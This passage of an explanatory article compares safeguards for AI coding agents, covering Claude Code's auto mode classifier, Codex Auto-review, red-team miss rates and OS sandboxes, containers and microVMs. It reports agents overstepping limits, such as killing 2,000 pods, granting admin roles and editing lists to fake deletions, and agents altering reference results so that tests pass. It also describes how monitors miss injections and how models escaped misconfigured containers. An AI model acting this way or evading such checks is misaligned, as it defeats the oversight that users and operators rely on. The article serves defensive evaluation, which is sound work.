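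Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product that did better, and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It has released totals but not the list of commands, and it cites no independent replication. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very wide. Even if developers at work were three times as attentive as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the clearly dangerous commands.

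### Which decisions are worth a person's attention

The evidence against asking people to approve every command doesn't show that they should stop reviewing what agents do. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems. People's judgement is most useful when they have information that the harness lacks, such as how much their group is willing to spend or whether a colleague still needs a set of files. They can answer these questions more reliably than they can assess a long shell command in the middle of other work.

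Before leaving for the night, the researcher could ask the agent for a plan that lists the number of runs, the mesh sizes and the expected cost. An unexpectedly high figure would alert her to the wrong mesh spacing before any job started. But approving the plan doesn't limit the agent to what it says. When she approves it in Claude Code, the session leaves plan mode, and what the agent can do next depends on the new mode and her permission rules. The first approval option on the menu normally starts auto mode.

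Merging, which adds finished changes to the shared version of the code, is another natural point for review. A reviewer can see all the changes together before they affect anyone else, and might notice that the agent has altered the reference results to make a test pass. OpenAI advises users to test and review Codex's changes as they would any colleague's. By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks the agent from merging a pull request (a proposed set of changes) that no person has approved.

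However, according to Anthropic, auto mode lets the agent push directly to the repository's main branch by default. A team that wants a person to review every change should therefore require that review on the server that hosts the repository. The server's rule applies to every push, no matter how the agent words its command.

Irreversible actions justify an interruption even in a mode with few prompts. A user can write ask rules for commands that destroy cloud resources or change a live database, and Claude Code will prompt in both auto mode and bypassPermissions. These rules still match text, so they can't guarantee a prompt. Codex always asks before using a connected tool that labels an action as destructive, but this depends on the tool's developer having added the label. Every prompt should list what the action would affect, which might have saved Grigorev's database.

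Important prompts should be easier to notice when there are fewer unimportant ones. Sandboxing is one way to reduce the number of prompts, because it limits the damage a command can do and so makes approval less necessary. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in internal use.

None of this helps if nobody is there to answer the prompt. When Claude Code runs without an interactive session, it starts in Manual mode by default and refuses any action that would need approval, unless a rule or another program approves it. That would protect the simulator's code, but the sweep might never start. The researcher would have to approve the submission before she left. She would also need a spending limit enforced by the cloud provider, because the command's text doesn't show how large the sweep is.

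## Can a second model approve actions in place of a person?

Claude Code's auto mode can keep a run going when nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, and Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Both sometimes allow actions that the user would have refused. Estimates of how often auto mode misses a harmful action range from about 6% to 81%, mostly because the testers chose very different actions.

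### How auto mode decides

Claude Code carries out many actions without consulting the second model. These include using read-only tools such as file search, taking any action that the user's narrower allow rules cover, and editing files in the project folder. Anthropic explains that skipping the check for edits keeps routine coding fast, and that users can review the edits later through version control.

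The remaining actions go to a classifier, a language model with instructions to allow or block each one. They include shell commands, web requests, calls to connected services and changes to files outside the project. The classifier works in two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
2. If the filter flags the action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. The action runs only if this stage allows it.

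Most actions pass the filter, so the slower reasoning is needed only occasionally.

The classifier is instructed to judge an action by what it would do, however the agent words the command. For example, if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier considers the script's contents. This avoids some weaknesses of rules that match text. The classifier must also treat anything the user didn't ask for as unauthorised, even if it would help the task. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage, searching for usable credentials and changing jobs that the agent didn't create.

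In the simulator task, the agent could edit the solver without a check, but the classifier would check each attempt to install the new library, compile the program or submit the sweep. It would probably allow the sweep, because the researcher asked for one, but it should stop the agent from submitting the jobs with another project's key.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the session isn't interactive, it ends the run instead.

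An agent can also hand part of its work to a helper agent. The classifier checks this handover because the helper receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so everything it does could look authorised. When the helper finishes, the classifier checks the helper's actions again, in case something the helper read has misled it. If the classifier finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but still passes them on.

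### What the classifier can't see

The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that a job is clearly the user's. It removes tool output because planted instructions usually enter a session that way.

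Anthropic also found that adding the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. Suppose the researcher asks the agent to cancel her stalled run. The agent lists the jobs on the cluster, picks number 4471 and issues a command to cancel it. The classifier receives the command but not the list, so it can't check whether the job belongs to her or to a colleague. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against prompt injection. By August 2026, it had given the classifier some extra facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes to the code.

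The user's own messages strongly influence which actions are approved. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, needed Claude Code to propose particular calls so that it could record auto mode's verdicts on them. When the instruction to propose a call was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call presented. To get a meaningful verdict, the study had to move the instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. Auto mode may therefore also treat instructions that the user has pasted from elsewhere as authorised.

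Anthropic has since made some exceptions. The classifier is supposed never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Before the agent reads tool output, a separate program scans it for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. An injection therefore succeeds only if the agent follows it despite any warning and the classifier accepts the resulting command.

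### Auto-review in Codex

Codex needs approval only to go beyond its sandbox, so there are fewer actions to review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when this feature is on, another agent answers these requests instead of the user, but the sandbox and its limits stay the same. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, this reviewer receives the planned action and recent context. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them.

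*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. About 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three. The user is therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, though the ratio depends on the work and the sandbox configuration.

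| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model reviews | Shell commands, web requests, calls to connected services and file changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What skips the review | Read-only tools, edits inside the project and actions under narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox permits, and commands under an allow rule |
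| Repeated refusals | Return control to the user, or end the run | Stop the run |
| Source code | Not released | Public |

Neither Claude Code nor Codex would necessarily detect an agent altering the simulator's reference results to make a test pass. The edit would skip Claude Code's classifier and stay inside Codex's sandbox.

OpenAI's tests gave broadly similar results to Anthropic's. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. The refusal rate for injections fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed the missed cases mostly because they weren't serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed.

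The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved in March 2026. This figure measures how rarely the reviewer interrupts work, not how accurate it is. If the employees had approved some dangerous requests by reflex, the reviewer would have scored higher by approving them too.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In tests, people and automated attackers misled it into approving commands. The researchers also say it won't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

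### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on real tool calls by its employees, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data. It published results for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
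| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage makes auto mode usable by cutting false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the branch's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

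The 17% is nine of the 52 actions, and with a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also omits harmful actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic included an action only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it afterwards. If the classifier tends to overlook the same things people do, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

Suppose agents make 10,000 calls and 20 of them are dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates, auto mode would miss about three of the dangerous calls and block the other 17. It would also block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless calls, so 17 of the 57 blocks, or about 30%, would be correct. If just two of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, about 4% of the blocks would be correct.

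A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent reads the reason for the block and tries another way. But false alarms make the number of blocks poor evidence of harm prevented. Gusto, a software company, found that roughly 10% of its sessions contained a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

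The risk over a whole run also differs from the miss rate for one action. If an agent made three attempts at something dangerous, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the classifier is likely to treat similar attempts alike and the agent often switches to something safer.

### Later evidence from Anthropic and its testers

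When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published the experiment with 1,053 testers and several other results, including its own analysis of sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

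This comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. Anthropic also doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If those systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented nothing. The result fits Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer, but it doesn't show that switching modes cuts a user's risk by more than half.

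Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of containers on a cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
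- A user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

Overeager actions like these caused the damage at PocketOS and elsewhere. These examples show that auto mode can prevent serious losses, but Anthropic doesn't say how many similar actions the mode allowed.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic examples that had passed the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response. Apollo then tested the new version, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

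Because the test included unseen attacks, it is better evidence of improvement than a retest on the original examples alone. However, Anthropic didn't report whether the stronger classifier also blocked more harmless actions. The miss rates come from Anthropic's announcement, because Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and lessons but doesn't include the rates. Neither company says who paid for the work.

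Anthropic commissioned the third evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which tested each model ten times on each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or enabling fraud.

| Model and harness | Successful attacks without a second model | Successful attacks with a second model |
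|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The 0% covers three Claude models with 720 attempts each. It is an impressive result for the whole product, but it shows little about the classifier, because almost no attacks succeeded without it. Codex had more room for improvement, and the attack success rate was about 70% lower with Auto-review. The sandbox may account for part of that difference, since the Codex runs without Auto-review used Full Access mode, which also removes the sandbox. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

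Repeating a scenario ten times tests the same attack ten times. If more than about 4% of scenarios like these could succeed, there would be a less than 5% chance of seeing no successes in 72 scenarios, but the test can't exclude a lower rate, such as 2% or 3%. It also can't rule out a kind of attack that Trajectory Labs didn't include. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an injection attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

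### The stress test with an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026). They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many of the requests were vague, but each had a fixed list of permitted targets. The other targets were similar to the permitted ones. For example, a user might ask Claude Code to cancel stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers when a colleague had jobs with similar names.

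The agent, Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond the request, and auto mode allowed 115 of them.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

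The file edits explain part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored objects in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the list instead, and the test counted this as a deletion. Most cloud storage doesn't work this way, so the overall figure probably overstates the risk in an ordinary project.

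But some projects keep files that control live systems, such as Grigorev's Terraform state file, which determined what the destroy command would remove. Anthropic's argument that users can review edits later is weaker for such files, because the damage may happen before anyone looks. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that edits Claude Code allows inside the working folder still skipped the classifier in version 2.1.288.

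The 70.3% miss rate is harder to discount because it includes only actions that the classifier reviewed. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload, not to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. They chose cases near the limit of what the user had authorised, while Anthropic used actions from everyday work that someone had already recognised as wrong. A user's miss rate will depend on how often her requests are ambiguous.

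Still, Anthropic had given vague requests to clean up branches and cancel jobs as examples of what auto mode is designed to catch. In this test, it allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised branch actions and 17 of 32 unauthorised job actions. One reason could be that tool output is removed before the classifier sees the session, so it has to infer who owns a job from the command and the user's words. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to commands affecting many targets instead of checking whether each target is permitted, though they call this part of their analysis exploratory.

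The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it. Each task ran only once in each mode, so the difference could be due to chance. The study used a single agent model and simulated command-line programs, and relied on a language model to judge the actions. A person rechecked 50 of those judgements and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would barely change the overall miss rate.

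Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the study, and its August announcement doesn't mention it. The company has changed the classifier since April, so the current miss rate on these tasks could be lower.

### What a second model can replace

The case for auto mode is strongest when the alternative is no check at all, or a person who approves everything by reflex. It is weaker for users who review every action carefully, and Anthropic itself says that switching would arguably be a step backwards for them.

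*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a small study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 simulated everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some approved each action themselves, some had a model review the actions, and others set rules in advance. The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model.

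People therefore did about six points better than the model, though a gap that small could easily be chance. The study used a different automated reviewer from Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and tasks such as email and payments. Participants saw at most 18 prompts, far fewer than many developers see in a day. The result suggests that people can be useful reviewers if the harness asks them about only a few actions.

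A second model is a poor substitute for a technical limit, because it may block most uploads but still allow one that the agent words differently. An attacker who finds a request that passes can reuse it. The model can also approve a command when its input doesn't show everything the command will run. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against a harmful package that the agent has an ordinary reason to install.

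Companies that use auto mode keep other controls in place. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, but its engineers write rules that forbid the most dangerous commands (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. One Gusto engineer turns auto mode off when he works on production systems and checks every tool call himself.

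For the overnight simulator job, auto mode could approve the installation and the build while the researcher sleeps. It would probably also approve the sweep with the wrong mesh spacing, because she asked for a sweep and the classifier checks whether she authorised the action, not whether the physics is right. She would still need the cloud provider's spending limit to cap the cost of that mistake.

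## How does an operating system confine the commands an agent runs?

An operating system can block a harmful action even after a person or a second model has approved the command that causes it. It checks whenever the running program tries to open a file or reach the network, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. Codex confines commands this way by default. Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but the user must turn it on.

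### System calls and the kernel

A program can do arithmetic on its own, but it needs the kernel to read a disk or send network traffic. It uses a system call to request each operation, such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to a server. The kernel normally checks whether the user's account has permission, then carries out the request or returns an error. A sandbox adds stricter limits, which the harness sets just before it starts the agent's command.

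On Linux, namespaces give a group of processes its own view of part of the system. Processes in a new mount namespace can have a different arrangement of files from the rest of the machine. A new network namespace starts with no connection to the outside world. Containers also use namespaces. Bubblewrap is a small program that creates namespaces and starts a command inside them, normally without administrator rights. Both Claude Code and Codex use it on Linux.

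Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex uses Bubblewrap to present the whole file system as read-only and then make chosen folders writable. According to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, third-party notes on the Codex source code, Bubblewrap then makes certain subfolders read-only again. This step comes last because each step overrides the one before, so making the parent folder writable afterward would make the subfolders writable too.

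Landlock attaches access rules to a process without changing its view of files. Salaün (2025) explains in *Landlock* that any process can restrict itself this way without special privileges. According to Linux kernel documentation, the process can add more rules later, but these can only narrow its access because every layer of rules must allow an action. If one layer permits writing to the project and `/tmp`, and another permits only the project, the process can write only to the project. Codex combined Landlock with Bubblewrap when Rombaut studied it, but by July 2026 it kept Landlock only as a fallback.

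A seccomp filter makes the kernel refuse certain types of system call. It can examine a call's type and simple numerical arguments but not file names, so it is unsuitable for a rule such as "write only in this folder". Claude Code uses seccomp to block Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Without that block, a confined command might get an unconfined program to act for it. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that access to the socket that controls Docker amounts to access to the whole machine. The seccomp filter is optional, so Linux users should check that it is installed.

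On macOS, both agents use the built-in Seatbelt framework. A Seatbelt profile lists what a program may read, write and connect to, and the kernel enforces it. Codex launches commands through Apple's `sandbox-exec` program, with a profile that matches the user's sandbox mode. On Windows, Codex has a native sandbox, while Claude Code's works only in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs.

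### Why the compiler is confined too

A new Linux process inherits the namespaces, Landlock rules and seccomp filter of the process that started it. Loading a different program into the process doesn't remove them. If the agent runs `make`, and `make` starts a shell that starts the compiler, all three run under the same limits. Seatbelt restrictions also pass to child processes. OpenAI's *Sandbox* names git, package managers and test runners among the tools that Codex confines in this way.

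Only processes started from inside the sandbox inherit its limits. If a command uses the Docker service to build something, a process that was already running outside the sandbox does the work, so the limits don't apply to the build.

### Three commands from the simulator job

Suppose the researcher works on Linux and has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, or is using Codex with its usual preset.

The agent first compiles the solver. The sandbox lets the compiler read the system's header files and write the new program into the project folder. The build succeeds without a prompt in Codex, and in Claude Code if the researcher has chosen the sandbox's auto-allow mode.

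The new library's install script then tries to add a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run whenever she opens a terminal. Her account owns the file, so the kernel would normally allow the change. Inside the sandbox, her home directory is read-only, so the kernel rejects the change with an error. In Lim and Neo's tests, agents often got around the protection on read-only files, but changing this file's permissions wouldn't make it writable, because the kernel refuses every write from the sandbox to her home directory.

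Finally, the test program tries to contact an unapproved server. In Codex, the connection fails because the sandbox has no network access, and the agent can ask for approval to exceed the sandbox's limits. Claude Code sends the traffic to a filtering proxy outside the sandbox, which holds the connection while Claude Code asks the user. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, she can refuse, allow it once or add the host to her settings. Nobody will answer at night, so she should add the package server to her settings before she leaves.

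### How the defaults compare

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On without being asked for | No | Yes, in the default permissions mode |
| Readable paths | Almost the whole computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials | The whole file system, unless the user narrows it |
| Writable paths | The project folder and a few folders for temporary files | The project folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp` |
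| Protected paths in the project | Claude Code's settings files, and git's hooks and configuration | The `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders |
| Network | No host until the user approves it | Off |
| If Linux lacks Bubblewrap | A warning, then commands run unconfined | A warning, then Codex tries a bundled substitute |

OpenAI says that Codex recommends read-only mode if the folder isn't under version control, presumably because the user would have no earlier version to restore.

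The `.git` folder holds a project's history, settings and hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically during events such as a commit. A hook written by the agent could run later from the researcher's own terminal, outside the sandbox. Codex avoids this by making the whole folder read-only, but the agent then has to leave the sandbox to commit its work. The runtime behind Claude Code's sandbox protects only the hooks and settings, so commits work normally, but a mistaken command could delete a local branch.

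If Bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the agent's commands unconfined, even when the sandbox is turned on in the settings. This is risky for an overnight job, because the researcher could easily miss the warning after moving to a rented server without Bubblewrap. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead.

File rules also don't cover keys stored in environment variables, the settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. Claude Code's sandboxed commands receive these variables by default, including any cloud keys. A separate setting removes Anthropic and cloud provider credentials.

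### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that effective confinement requires limits on both file and network access. Without a network limit, an agent under an attacker's control could read the researcher's SSH keys and send them out. If only its network access were limited, the agent could still regain that access by altering a file that an unconfined program uses.

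By default, Claude Code lets any sandboxed command read those keys, so it relies mostly on the network limit to protect them. The 2025 announcement claims that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys", but the later documentation warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leave, partly because many people can store things there. If the researcher approves GitHub to download a library, the keys become less safe.

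She can restore some of that protection by making the keys unreadable. Claude Code lets her block reading in her whole home directory except the project folder. Codex has similar controls, and an example configuration in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets commands write to a project but denies them access to every file ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords.

Widening the file limits can also weaken the network limit. Suppose the library's installer needs to write to a folder of programs in her home directory. If she grants access to the whole folder, a harmful installer could replace a program that she later runs outside the sandbox, with full network access. Installing the library inside the project is safer.

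### The 84% figure

Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. At that rate, a developer who would otherwise read 200 prompts a day would read 32, reducing the time spent on them from 50 minutes to eight.

The announcement doesn't report how many people used the sandbox or for how long. It calls the reduction safe but gives no count of harmful actions before and after. The figure dates from October 2025, before auto mode existed, so it can't show how many prompts a sandbox saves people who use auto mode, which already removes most of them.

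The number of approval prompts also depends on the sandbox's mode. In auto-allow mode, commands that stay inside the boundary run without approval, unless they match a deny rule or try to delete something critical, such as the home directory. In regular permissions mode, the same boundary applies but the usual prompts remain.

In auto-allow mode, a shell command can change files in the project without the user's approval, even if Claude Code's editing tool would have needed approval for the same change. The sandbox protects the rest of the machine but not these files, so the researcher still needs version control and a copy of the reference results elsewhere.

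### Running a failed command outside the sandbox

Some legitimate commands fail in a sandbox because they need a blocked host or folder. In Claude Code, the agent requests a retry outside the sandbox by setting the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter, and the usual permission rules apply to the retry. Anthropic includes this option so that one incompatible tool doesn't make the user abandon the sandbox.

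The option brings back the weaknesses of approval at a point where a mistake can do more damage. For an unattended run, the researcher can choose strict sandbox mode, in which Claude Code ignores the parameter.

Even in strict mode, users can list commands that always run outside the sandbox. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests listing it. On a Mac, Anthropic also suggests listing `gcloud` and `terraform`, which may fail to verify secure connections under Seatbelt. The command that submits the researcher's sweep may therefore be one of the few that run unconfined.

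A company can require the sandbox for all its developers and turn off retries, but Claude Code has no setting that stops a developer from adding commands to the list of exceptions.

Rombaut found that Codex has a tool that lets the model request wider access during a session, which he says makes its permissions "a negotiable resource". Setting the approval policy to "never" stops these requests while keeping the sandbox. Some tasks will then fail, so it is worth testing the whole job under that policy before leaving it to run overnight.

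### Confining the whole agent

Claude Code's built-in sandbox wraps each shell command separately. The harness runs outside the sandbox, and so do its tools for reading and editing files, the MCP servers that connect it to other services, and its hooks. Hooks are commands that the user sets to run at certain moments, such as a formatter after every edit.

Permission rules can cover part of this gap. Claude Code adds the user's deny rules for reading and editing files to the sandbox's configuration, so a single rule against reading the SSH folder applies to both the built-in reading tool and a Python script that tries to open the keys, but not to MCP servers or hooks. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox is not sufficient for fully unattended runs, even in auto mode.

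The alternative is to start Claude Code itself inside a sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program, does this with the same Bubblewrap and Seatbelt mechanisms. The file tools then run inside the sandbox, and the hooks and MCP servers that Claude Code starts inherit its limits, just as the compiler inherits the limits on `make`. Anthropic still describes the runtime as a beta research preview.

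The outer boundary has to be wider because the harness needs more access than a compiler does. It must reach Anthropic's servers and write to its own configuration and temporary folders. An agent could use that access to add a hook or a permission rule to the configuration, which would take effect the next time someone starts Claude Code without the sandbox. Anthropic advises users to block writes to the parts of the configuration that Claude Code loads at startup.

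The runtime blocks some dangerous writes automatically. At the top level of the project, these include changes to git hooks, shell start-up files and the file that lists MCP servers. On macOS, it checks each write as it happens, so the protection extends to repositories the agent creates during the session. On Linux, it lists the protected files at launch, so it doesn't protect the hooks of a repository the agent downloads later. Anthropic recommends that Linux users review anything the session created before they use it.

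Wrapping the whole process doesn't give the agent its own kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could still expose the host.

### Eleven agents compared

Barbaste and colleagues compared the isolation built into eleven agents. Their source for Claude Code dates from March 2026, and their sources for most of the other agents date from July.

| Isolation available | Agents |
|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Codex, Gemini CLI, and Claude Code if the user turns it on |
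| Containers or other separate environments | OpenHands, mini-swe-agent, Hermes |
| None | Aider, Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, OpenClaw |

Five of the eleven therefore have no such boundary. One of the five, OpenClaw, is mainly a personal assistant that passes coding work to other agents. Without it, the count is four of ten. Mistral Vibe can give the agent a separate working copy of a project, which keeps its edits apart but doesn't stop a command from reaching other files.

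The table shows what each agent offers, but a given user may not have switched all of it on. Hermes, for example, can run commands in a container or directly on the user's machine, where it has no operating-system sandbox of its own. Rombaut classed Gemini CLI as having no isolation. The two studies examined different versions, and Rombaut may also have judged the agent by its default settings.

Size doesn't explain which agents have a sandbox. Hermes and OpenCode are among the largest but don't have one. Their developers worked on other safeguards, such as scanning files for planted instructions or analysing the structure of a command before it runs. Building a sandbox for several operating systems takes thousands of lines of code, which developers then have to maintain.

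Pi's developers deliberately leave out a built-in sandbox, arguing in their documentation that a partial sandbox inside the agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This concern is reasonable, since a user could easily assume that Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers MCP servers, which it doesn't. But the argument is only against relying on a partial boundary, and Pi's users can add a boundary with an extension that uses Anthropic's sandbox runtime or a small virtual machine.

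## When does an agent need its own container or virtual machine?

The sandboxes built into Codex and Claude Code run every command on the host's kernel. That is often good enough for one person watching an agent work on her own project. An agent needs a separate kernel when it runs unreviewed code next to something valuable, when several customers' agents share a machine, or when its work includes building containers.

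### What a container shares with its host

A container starts from an image, a package of the files and programs it needs. Besides namespaces, it normally uses control groups, a kernel feature that limits the memory and processor time its processes can use. If an agent in a container deletes everything it can find, it destroys the container's files and any host folders the user has attached, but it can't reach the keys in her home directory.

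Programs in a container still send their system calls to the host's kernel. According to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), Linux has roughly 340 system calls, and Docker's default seccomp filter blocks only 40 to 50 of them. A flaw in any of the others could let code in one container take over the kernel, and therefore the host and every other container on it.

The boundary can also fail even when the kernel works correctly. A flaw disclosed in 2024 in runc, the standard program for starting containers, left open a handle to the host's files. A container could use it to reach those files even though its namespaces were intact. Three more runc flaws followed in 2025. Anyone who relies on containers therefore has to keep the container software as up to date as the kernel.

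Configuration matters just as much. Developers sometimes start a container in Docker's privileged mode to get one extra permission, but this mode also removes the seccomp filter, the other limits on administrator powers and the isolation of hardware devices, which can leave the container weaker than an ordinary one. In 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, advanced models told to leave a container often succeeded when the container had a common configuration mistake.

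### How gVisor and microVMs add a kernel

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. When a compiler opens a source file, the system call goes to the Sentry. The Sentry can't open files itself, so it sends the request to a separate process, the gofer, which checks it and opens the file. The Sentry handles about 200 system calls but uses only about 70 of the host's to do so. A seccomp filter blocks it from making any others.

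*Improved gVisor file system performance for GKE, Cloud Run, App Engine* (Ranjan and Voznika, 2023) explains that gVisor's design assumes a malicious container can take over the Sentry. The gofer and the filter exist to contain it if that happens.

A microVM runs its own complete Linux kernel, and the processor's virtualisation hardware keeps its memory separate from the host's. The compiler's system call goes to this guest kernel, which reads from a virtual disk. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, emulates the disk and the network card. The host therefore handles simple requests to move blocks of data instead of the agent's system calls.

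Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor that AWS released in 2018 for running customers' short programs. AWS says it emulates only a disk, a network card and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. LWN put its size at about 50,000 lines of code, compared with well over a million for QEMU, an older and more general emulator. Kata Containers also isolates programs in virtual machines but works with ordinary container tools, so a team can keep its existing container images.

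| | What answers the agent's system calls | What must fail before the agent's code controls the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, the container software or the configuration |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, and then either the gofer or the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can still reach |
| MicroVM | The guest kernel | The virtual machine monitor, the host's virtualisation code or the processor's virtualisation features |

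The table's last column omits the guest kernel because an agent often has administrator rights inside a microVM and so could control that kernel.

shayon.dev ranks microVMs above gVisor for security. *Tracekit Box* makes the same judgement: *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker machine, partly because the host can then choose exactly which channels the job gets. Both rankings are arguments from design. They rest on the hardware boundary and the small amount of exposed code, and neither source counts actual escapes. The Sentry has had security flaws of its own, though an attacker would need a further one to reach the host.

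### Start-up, memory and compile times

Khan (2026), in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, found that an ordinary Docker container took 1.16 seconds to start on a cloud hard disk and about 0.57 seconds on a solid-state drive. Image size made almost no difference to startup time once the image was on the machine.

According to LWN, Firecracker's monitor starts in about 12 milliseconds on an AWS test server, and the guest needs another 125 milliseconds to launch its first program. That is faster than Khan's containers, but the times aren't directly comparable because Khan timed everything Docker does and the Firecracker measurement ends before the virtual machine has loaded anything useful. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up time in its tests to Docker itself.

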